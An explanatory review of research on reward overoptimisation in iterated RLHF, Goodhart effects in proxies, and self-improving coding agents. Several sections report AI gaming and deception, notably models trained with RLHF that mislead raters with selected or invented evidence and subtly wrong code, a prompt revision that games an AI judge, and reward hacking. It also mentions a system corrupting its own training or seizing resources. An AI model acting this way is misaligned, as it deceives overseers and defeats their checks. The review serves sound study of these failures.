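In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy for 6,000 steps with a very light KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7B gold reward model supplied all the labels. They ran all but one configuration with eight random seeds. The other, which used only the newest data and newest reward model and restarted the policy each round, had four.

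In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, all three ways of combining the preference data kept it positive even at high KL, provided that the policy restarted from the supervised model (the reference policy) in each round. The gap between proxy and gold had also narrowed. The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

| Part | Options | Result |
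|---|---|---|
| Preference data | newest round only; a sample from all rounds, same total size; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling was slightly better than newest only. |
| Reward models | newest only; average score of all; lowest score of any; average of their weights | The newest model did about as well as either kind of average. With 160M models, average and lowest score came close to pooled data. |
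| Policy's starting point | supervised model; previous policy; a blend of the previous round's start and result | The supervised model was best. The blend improved steadily but stayed behind. Starting from the previous policy was worst. |

The pooled runs don't isolate the effect of fresh feedback, because by the fourth round their reward model has been trained on four times as much data as in the first. The experiment lacks a control trained on equally many comparisons from the starting policy alone. The newest-only runs are better evidence, because their fourth reward model avoided the collapse with no more data than the first. The origin of the answers must therefore matter as well as their number.

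The results fit neither assumption behind $\beta d\log k$. The most successful runs restarted from the supervised model each round, so their distances did not accumulate. Their coefficients must have changed, since the gold reward held up much better at high KL in later rounds. The runs that continued from the previous policy come closest to the procedure the formula assumes, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

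According to the formula, one reason for that failure is that more rounds help only if each is short. With the coefficients from the example, a round of 200 nats covers a distance of 14.1 and ends with a gold reward of −0.84, so four such rounds in a row would lose 3.4. Resetting the policy undoes this loss but keeps the reward model's training on the labels.

### Why the gains flatten and some policies stay stuck

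For most methods, improvements became small after three rounds. Wolf and colleagues observed that the improvements shrank along with the gap between proxy and gold. This makes sense when the policy restarts each round. Once the reward model ranks the policy's answers nearly as the gold model does, a better reward model can raise the result only to what the same training would achieve with the gold reward.

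The logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula makes the second, third and fourth rounds add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 times $\beta d$. Those increments come from dividing a fixed distance into smaller steps. Wolf and colleagues gave every round its full 6,000 steps, so the flattening doesn't support the logarithm.

Every method left some error after four rounds. The researchers put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the mismatch grew again at high KL. The reward model had been trained on answers from the previous policy, and the new policy could still produce answers unlike those.

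Further rounds are not guaranteed to settle down either. Wolf and colleagues use a result from performative prediction, which studies models that alter the data they later learn from. Repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can violate the last condition, since a slight change in scores may make a very different policy optimal. The factor $s$ in the answer-length example measures this sensitivity, and at $s=1$ the policy never settled.

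The policies that failed to recover had lost entropy during prolonged optimisation, so they produced nearly the same answer every time. Comparing two almost identical answers gives the reward model little information, and their nearly equal scores leave the optimiser almost no gradient. Even a corrected reward model can't reinforce an answer that the policy never produces. Seeds that had overoptimised strongly also continued to perform badly under blending.

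### Larger models and faster updates

Four rounds with a 410M policy say little about current practice. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9B Gemma model on up to 200,000 simulated human choices. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They compared four procedures:

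- Offline RLHF collects all choices from the starting policy before any optimisation.
- Periodic RLHF starts again after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, with a new reward model trained on all the choices so far.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch.
- Information-directed exploration also updates after every batch, and asks for a choice between the two answers on which an ensemble of 100 small reward networks disagrees most.

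All three alternatives clearly beat offline RLHF. With fewer than 20,000 choices, exploration reached a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 choices to reach. Only part of this advantage comes from fresh answers, because exploration also picks more informative questions. The paper's main projection, that exploration with a million choices would match offline RLHF with a billion, is much less certain because it extrapolates the offline curve from 200,000 choices to a billion.

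Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches, with the win rate falling despite constant new feedback, which counts against the idea that fresh labels are enough. They prevented the fall, without lowering the learning rate, by making a small change to the policy update. The training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats its rival, minus one half. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so the two signals cancel out. The change adds a small positive constant to each signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat its own answers overall. The researchers do not explain why this works, but old labels are an unlikely cause of the fall because new ones arrive every 64 prompts.

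*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a Meta model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. For each generation, the team sampled recent user conversations, had annotators rank alternative replies, and retrained the reward models. They discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models would not learn to favour those features.

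Meta measured the target, engagement, directly in week-long randomised trials. Seven of the eight models released after launch increased both the breadth of engagement (by up to 8.8%) and its depth (by up to 19.4%) over the baseline. If new models had been no better than the baseline, the probability of at least seven of the eight succeeding would have been about 4%. This is good evidence that the process as a whole kept producing real gains. It doesn't show how much the reward models contributed, because each release also had to pass other evaluations first, and there was no parallel line of models that kept an old reward model for comparison.

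Other researchers try to keep the reward model current without collecting new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method in which the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt at every step, and the reward model trains on them with a self-supervised objective before scoring them. This may well reduce the mismatch between the two models. But it adds no new outside judgement, so it has no obvious way to detect that people would dislike a whole class of answers that the reward model favours.

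### Can retraining make the errors worse?

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that it can. Today's policy determines tomorrow's training data for the reward model, but standard optimisation treats the reward model as fixed. They derived the term that this leaves out. In a simplified form, for a reward model $r$ trained by squared error on the true quality $V$, the missing term for an answer $y$ is proportional to

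$$-\big(r(y)-V(y)\big)\,\|\nabla r(y)\|^2,$$

where the last factor measures how strongly a training step on $y$ changes the score of $y$. The term is negative for overrated answers. A policy trained with it would avoid them, because the next labels are going to lower their scores anyway. A policy trained without it exploits them, and Gauthier and colleagues claim that the resulting data can reinforce the very errors that the policy exploits.

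An accurate label on an overrated answer should correct its score if the reward model is flexible enough, but the straight line from the answer-length example isn't. If the policy has written answers centred on 50 words in one round and on 350 in the next, the best line through both sets is flat, and the score no longer depends on length. Pooling, the best method in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, would remove the signal entirely in this case.

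Gauthier and colleagues found the same dependence on capacity in a simulation with ten-dimensional outputs and a small neural network as the reward model. The network received five new, perfectly labelled outputs per round and kept the last 50. Standard training approached the best output and then drifted away from it, while training with the extra term reached it. Standard training did substantially better when the reward model had more capacity.

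Their test with a 1B language model is less convincing. On 817 questions, the version with the correction beat standard training in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. But this version uses the source of the preference labels to choose between candidate answers, which gives it direct information about the target that the standard method lacks. A version without that access won 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties. The reported $p$-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

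### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made a more general case for continual retraining. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain counts. In such situations, developers don't need to foresee every unusual case. When a new kind of case appears, the system handles it badly until the developers retrain it on that kind of case. If the reward is correct, these temporary failures do little harm in total.

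Let $\rho$ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, $\tau$ the number of decisions that pass before new data affects the system, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is to lose no more than about $\rho\tau\sqrt{T}$ in total compared with a system that pursues the right objective, or $\rho\tau/\sqrt{T}$ per decision. With $\rho=1$ and $\tau=100$, and ignoring constants, the average loss is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. If a single decision can lose a million, the bound after 100 million decisions is an average loss of 10,000 per decision, which is too high to offer any protection.

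The premise that the reward is correct is the hardest to satisfy. In the formal version, the reward for a decision is its effect on expected utility if the system behaves well from then on. Nobody can calculate that when the consequences take years to appear, and Christiano accepts that a practical version would have to use the best available estimate. The experiments with gold rewards meet this premise only because they define the gold reward as correct.

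Retraining must also be quick. Asghari and colleagues updated after every 64 prompts, but Meta released its eight models over about nine months, so an error could stay in use for weeks.

The argument also assumes that training will find the better behaviour. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate is proven for gradient descent on convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks when a good model is easy to find, but says contrary experimental results would change his mind. The policies that never recovered in Wolf and colleagues' experiment are some evidence against him, since correct new labels arrived in every round. They are not decisive, because 6,000 steps between rounds is a long delay and restarting the policy avoided the problem.

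Whether stakes are low depends on what the system can do. A chat model that answers a question badly can do better the next time, but an agent with permission to delete a company's records can cause a permanent loss before anyone has labelled the decision. The low-stakes premise also fails if a system can corrupt its own training, or take control of resources, faster than people can retrain it. Even when each decision is low-stakes, thousands of small changes can add up to serious harm if the people who judge them don't understand what each one does. More frequent labels would not help, because the labels would be wrong.

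### Errors that all raters share

Suppose a rater's judgement of an answer equals the answer's true quality, plus an error $b$ that every rater makes, plus random noise. Averaging over more raters shrinks the noise, and labelling the current policy's answers keeps the reward model accurate about what raters will say, but neither affects $b$. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Asghari and colleagues could have detected such an error, because in both experiments the model that supplied the labels also judged the final policies.

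In the answer-length example, suppose every rater overrates answers by one point per hundred words. The labels then follow $5x-x^2$, which peaks at 250 words. With small steps and new labels in every round, the policy lengthens its answers past 200 words and settles at 250, where true quality has dropped from 4 to 3.75. As the answers grow from 200 to 250 words, raters score them higher in every round. If raters overrate by four points per hundred words, the policy settles at 400 words, where true quality is 0.

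## What happens when the score and the target measure different things?

More data of the same kind can't correct some errors in a proxy, such as those caused by raters who all overrate long answers or by a test suite that omits a requirement. How much harm such an error does, and how soon, depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges and how often the policy already produces them.

### Two flawed scores

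*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* has an example with five possible outputs and two proxies:

| Output | Share of the starting policy's outputs | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The largest error is 0.9 in both proxies. Proxy A makes it on e, which the starting policy almost never produces, and it also overrates d. Proxy B makes it on a, which is half of what the policy produces. Best-of-n gives these averages:

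| Samples $n$ | Proxy A score | True reward under A | Proxy B score | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, selection at first replaces the worthless output a with b and c, which the proxy scores almost correctly. Output d or e is selected whenever either appears, but only 28% of batches of eight contain one. With batches of 100, 98% do, and the true reward has dropped below its starting value. Under proxy B, the overrated output is already common, so the true reward falls from the first step.

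Other ways of optimising give similar curves. When the outputs were reweighted under a gradually weaker KL penalty, the true reward under proxy A peaked at about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40, while under proxy B it fell from the start. The paper also tested a stand-in for prompt editing that could shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Under proxy A, whose error is rare, this restriction protected the target. The method never reached the point of producing mostly e, and the true reward ended at 0.60. The restriction did not protect the target under proxy B, whose error is common, and the true reward ended at 0.04.

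A policy's distance from the starting policy is an unreliable guide to how much undeserved proxy score it has gained. Suppose the starting policy produces three outputs with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the proxy wrongly scores the second as 1 and correctly scores the others as 0. A policy that produces the outputs with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.28 nats from the starting policy, and its average proxy score has fallen from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy with probabilities 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is only 0.013 nats away, but its average proxy score has risen to 0.40.

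A KL budget limits how much the proxy's average overestimate can grow. If the proxy's error varies over a range of width $M$, the growth is at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With $M=1$, a budget of 0.02 nats limits the growth to 0.1. A budget of 2 nats gives a limit of 1, which is no restriction because it equals the full width of the error range.

### The next gain depends on the current correlation

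Under the starting policy, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward and proxy B has one of −0.43. Measuring the target on a modest sample of that policy's outputs would reveal that proxy B is useless, but it would make proxy A look excellent.

A result from 2026 makes the role of this correlation exact for one common training method, success conditioning, in which developers sample outputs, keep those that pass some test and train the policy to imitate them. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that output $y$ truly succeeds and $\tilde q(y)$ the probability that it passes the proxy test. Under the current policy, let their means be $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ and their standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$. Imitating the outputs that pass changes the probability of $y$ from $\pi(y)$ to $\pi(y)\tilde q(y)/\tilde\mu$, so the average true success rate changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(q,\tilde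 q)/\tilde\mu$. With a perfect test the change would be $\sigma^2/\mu$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{gain from imitating proxy successes}}{\text{gain from imitating true successes}} = \mathrm{corr}(q,\tilde q)\cdot\frac{\tilde\sigma/\tilde\mu}{\sigma/\mu}.$$

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the general version, which holds for the expected immediate benefit at every point in a sequence of decisions. The last factor compares how sharply the two tests separate outputs, relative to their averages. It can make a gain or loss larger, but the correlation alone determines whether there is a gain or a loss. If the correlation is high enough, a proxy that separates outputs more sharply than the true criterion can produce a larger gain in one round than the true criterion would.

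We can apply the formula to the five outputs by treating each reward as a probability of passing. One round of imitation under proxy A raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.65, close to the 0.68 that a perfect test would give. One round under proxy B lowers it to 0.27. Four rounds under proxy A raise the true reward to 0.70, and the fifth lowers it. By then c, d and e make up 89% of the policy's outputs, and proxy A ranks those three in the reverse order of their true rewards. Its correlation with the target under the current policy has fallen from 0.93 to slightly below zero, even though the proxy itself has not changed.

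Raising the threshold for success can have the same effect. In Russo's example, a policy chooses at random among 100 options. One option reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but vary between very low and very high returns. If success means a return above 0.8, the reliable option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile option 30%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 changes these rates to 1.5% and 6%, so imitating the successes shifts the policy towards the volatile options. Russo found that moderately high thresholds improved the average return more than conditioning on the true return did, but thresholds that were too high reduced it. These results are for the exact update, without errors from finite data and imperfect training.

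### How far the first correlation can carry

Developers usually measure the target once, at the start, and then optimise for many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound covers this case, since it combines the starting correlation with a penalty for how far the policy has moved. For proxy A it is surprisingly tight:

| Samples $n$ | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | at least +0.30 | +0.37 |
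| 32 | at least +0.17 | +0.18 |
| 100 | at least −0.13 | −0.02 |

The bound requires a positive correlation, so it doesn't apply to proxy B. For proxy A, it only compares the optimised policy with the starting one. The bound still guarantees an overall gain at best-of-32, although each sample added after the eighth lowered the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same comparison to define reward hacking. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. By this definition, hacking under proxy A begins only at best-of-87. The definition works well for deciding whether a system has become worse than what it replaced, but a developer can't use it to decide when to stop optimising.

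Their experiments also show why it matters what the penalty measures. In one simulator, the policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The true reward is the patients' health, while the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. Without a penalty, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands). The usual KL penalty, which measures how much the policy's choices differ from the starting policy's in the same situation, prevented the collapse but gave −73.4, slightly worse than not optimising. Giving a little less insulin each time barely changes any single choice, but over time it takes glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

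A $\chi^2$ penalty on the policy's actions and the situations it encounters, including glucose levels, gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on patients' health directly. But Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty weight, and finding that weight requires measuring the true reward. A developer who can't measure that reward may therefore get worse results.

The bound has the same requirement, because it depends on the proxy's correlation with the target itself. If a developer's only labels come from raters who overrate long answers, the measured correlation will be with those ratings, and the bound will guarantee only that the ratings rise.

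### Why no proxy is safe for every policy

An unhackable proxy, which never ranks a worse policy above a better one on the target objective, would make this measuring unnecessary. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show why such proxies are rare.

Suppose a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each one is worth 1. The owner gives the robot one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but none for the kitchen. If the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, this proxy is safe because the kitchen is worth no more than any room that earns a point, so a plan with more points is never worth less. If only the attic earns a point, the proxy fails, since cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

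Whether a score can safely ignore differences in value also depends on what the values are. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, giving one point for each clean room never misranks two plans. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the score ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points, value 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (1 point, value 3).

The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random, as trained policies usually do. For example, the first proxy gives points for the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic on half of days averages 0.5 points and a value of 0.5, while one that cleans the kitchen every day gets no points and a value of 1. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the score but lowers the target.

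A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Adjusting a stochastic policy can change these frequencies by arbitrarily small amounts in any feasible direction. So if two rewards rank policies differently at all, some small change will raise one and lower the other. This is true even among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because small changes in every feasible direction are still possible.

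For finite lists of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues' original theorem stated that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies on the list behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one straight line. A list of two policies with different true rewards shows why the correction is necessary. Any proxy that scores them differently either ranks them in the same order as the true reward, which makes it equivalent, or reverses the order, which makes it hackable.

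When a developer chooses among 100 finished versions, the theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, because the list is finite. But it doesn't show how to recognise one without knowing the true reward, which limits its practical value.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any pair of policies that the proxy misranks, including pairs that no training run would compare. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would undervalue one. The theorem shows only that inspecting the proxy is not enough, and that a developer also needs to know which policies optimisation is likely to reach.

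### Why the target can turn without any surprise

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a fall can also happen when the proxy has exactly the same flaw everywhere.

Suppose a support agent has nine hours a day to divide between $x$ hours of answering questions and $y$ hours of checking the answers. The true value is $x+2y$ and the proxy score is $2x+y$. Starting from zero hours of each, the score rises fastest when the agent adds two hours of answering for each hour of checking. The agent reaches the nine-hour limit at $x=6$ and $y=3$, where the score is 15 and the value is 12. From there, the agent can raise the score only by replacing checking with answering. When no checking is left, the score is 18 and the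 value has dropped to 9.

The proxy gave checking the wrong weight from the first hour. This did no harm while there was spare time, because both activities could increase together. It began to do harm once all the time was in use, because more of one activity then meant less of the other. The nail factory in *Constructing Goodhart* goes wrong for a similar reason.

A limit on hours doesn't always make the value fall. With a proxy score of $x+1.5y$, the agent reaches nine hours with a value of 14.4. It then raises its score by moving time from answering to checking, and the value keeps rising to 18. This proxy still gives checking too little weight, but it correctly scores an hour of checking higher than an hour of answering.

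Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in this space. If the angle between them is less than 90° and the starting policy is in the interior, following the steepest climb in the proxy raises both rewards at first. When the path reaches a face, it must continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face changes the direction again, so the true reward may also start to fall there. The true reward is more likely to fall later in the climb and when the angle between the two rewards is larger.

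The experiments used small simulated environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. Blending randomly drawn pairs of rewards produced proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 results, the true reward peaked during optimisation and ended lower. Because the method computed the optimised policies almost exactly, a poorly trained reward model or a noisy training run can't explain these falls.

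The 19.3% figure counts drops of any size and depends on the mix of environments and the random choice of rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. People design real proxies to resemble the target, which should make failures rarer, but the environments were also tiny compared with any that a language model operates in.

### When every accepted update makes things worse

A trade-off at a limit can also make an automatic check on updates give the wrong result. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a chain of programs in which each new version does better than the last on a timed test but solves fewer tasks overall.

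With 100 tasks, the first program solves all of them but is too slow to finish any within the time limit. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Update | Solved within the limit | Solved slowly | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

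The check accepts every update because it compares only timed scores, and it does so without error. By the last update, the timed and target scores are equal. Someone who compared only their levels would conclude that the timed test had become perfectly accurate, even though the target score fell at every update while the timed score rose.

The same construction works with any number of tasks, so a larger test with the same time limit would not help. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally re-evaluating with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss immediately.

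The proof shows that such a chain is possible, but not that a real search would find it. It assumes that each speed-up comes with a new failure, whereas a developer would hope for updates that make a program faster without breaking anything. And if the developer has no use for a late answer, the timed score is the target and all 50 updates are real improvements.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

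Human judgement can also be a flawed measure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to measure how RLHF changes the gap between raters' approval and correctness.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs produced before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

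The researchers trained the reading model with rewards from two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare language models. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
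| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +18.3 points |

The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In programming, approval and the raters' error rate rose by almost exactly the same amount, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs.

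The first reading result is worse than the small rise in approval suggests. The raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random. If correctness had stayed the same, the figures would mean that raters wrongly approved about 11 more answers in every hundred and wrongly rejected about 5 more.

The raters' comments give some idea of how this happened. After training, the reading model more often supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, or with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some passed every test the rater wrote but failed on other inputs. One detection method had almost perfectly identified flaws that other researchers planted in a model, but it did no better than chance here.

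One objection to the programming reward is that training a model to pass only two simple tests can lead it to neglect everything else. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because raters in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' judgements, compared with 0.63 between two raters. It therefore imitated these raters fairly well, but not a developer who runs a full test suite. The reading results don't depend on this choice.

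The time limits also matter. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of people with no time limit, so the error was avoidable. More raters with three minutes each would still all tend to be swayed by a convincing argument. Giving raters more time to check would change what is being measured.

Both models are from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how often current systems mislead people. But they show that ordinary RLHF can raise approval without raising correctness, even when raters are trying to find the right answer.

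An AI judge can have a similar weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case from a production system in which an automatic search revised a prompt and a model judged the results. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a single incident without a controlled comparison, but it is informative because precision was also measured. Judged by the approval rate alone, the revision would have looked like a major improvement.

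### Training on the leaderboard's own data

Chatbot Arena, the source of one of Wen and colleagues' rewards, had become the standard public ranking of language models by 2025. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

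"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Chatbot Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In experiments to measure how useful this data is for training, raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the arena's distribution, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Singh and colleagues interpret the advantage as overfitting to the arena at the expense of general quality. The ArenaHard result alone can't establish that, because training on many real conversations might also make a model better at everything else. Separating the two explanations requires a test outside the arena. Wen and colleagues' second reading model provides a partial test. Training it on a reward fitted to arena votes raised approval by 9.4 points but hardly affected correctness. This supports the overfitting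 interpretation but doesn't prove it, because the comparison involves a different model, a different way of using the votes and only one task.

The study also found that some providers could test many versions in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would be about two standard errors too high on average because of noise. Fresh votes on the published version would remove this error, but not an advantage that came from training on arena data, because the new voters would have the same preferences as the old ones.

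Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the arena was showing one of their models less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and they based most of the analysis on arena records that others can check. However, they estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of comparisons its models took part in.

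Whether a higher arena score is misleading also depends on whom a developer wants to serve. For a general chat product whose customers resemble the arena's voters, doubling the win rate on ArenaHard is good evidence of progress on the target. For a tool that lawyers use to check contracts, the same gain could come entirely from a style that voters like, so the developer would have to measure accuracy on contracts to know whether the tool had improved.

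## Does a higher score today mean faster improvement later?

Building the next version of a system from the current top scorer, as developers usually do, can be a mistake even when the score measures the target perfectly. The goal is to pick a version with high descendant performance, meaning that the versions built from it perform well. A tangled program that solves many tasks may be harder to extend than a plain one that solves fewer. The most direct evidence comes from coding agents that rewrite their own code, because each run produces a family tree that lets researchers compare an agent's score with those of its descendants.

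### Breeding from high scorers

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected long-term utility. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their search starts from one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. Each iteration has four steps:

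1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but gives every agent some chance.
2. A fixed procedure turns the parent's test logs into a proposal for one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it still works, 50 more. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

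The first agent solved 20.0% of the test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The method assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. This is plausible, but a benchmark task specifies the problem to fix, while an agent modifying its own code must make changes that will help on many future tasks.

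An agent's current score may not reliably predict how much its descendants will improve. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, yet their line later beat every earlier agent. A search that built only on the current leader would have abandoned that line. On 60 tasks, however, chance alone moves a score by about 6 percentage points, so a small dip may not reflect any real loss of ability.

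Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its gains tapered off quickly. This supports letting the modifying agent change during a run, but it doesn't show that the agents with the highest benchmark scores are the best modifiers.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption directly. They define an agent's descendant performance (in their terms, "clade-metaproductivity") as

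$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big],$$

where $C(a)$ contains agent $a$ and all the descendants it will have when the search ends, and $U$ is an agent's average success rate. They proved that anyone who knew this quantity exactly could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, in a simplified setting where only the final agent counts, each modification costs one unit of budget and proofs are free.

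Nobody knows it exactly during a search, so they estimate it by pooling the test results of an agent and all its descendants so far. An invented example shows how the ranking can change:

| Agent | Tasks it solved | Tasks its descendants solved | Own score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 60% | 42% |
| Second | 8 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 40% | 56% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to breed from the first agent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine from the second. To choose a parent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its pooled score, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for families with few test results, so agents from new families are sometimes chosen. The system also separates testing from breeding, and adds an agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to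 the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

To check the estimate, Wang, Piękos and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants in the finished search trees, excluding the agent itself. They then correlated that score with each method's prediction. They removed the whole branch containing the best descendant from the pooled estimate, because including that descendant's own results would have given the estimate an unfair advantage. SICA in the table is an earlier self-improving coding agent that, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, relies on an agent's own performance.

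| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted columns count predictions more heavily when they are based on more tests. An agent's own score clearly predicts something about its descendants, but correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 account for only 7% to 20% of the variation.

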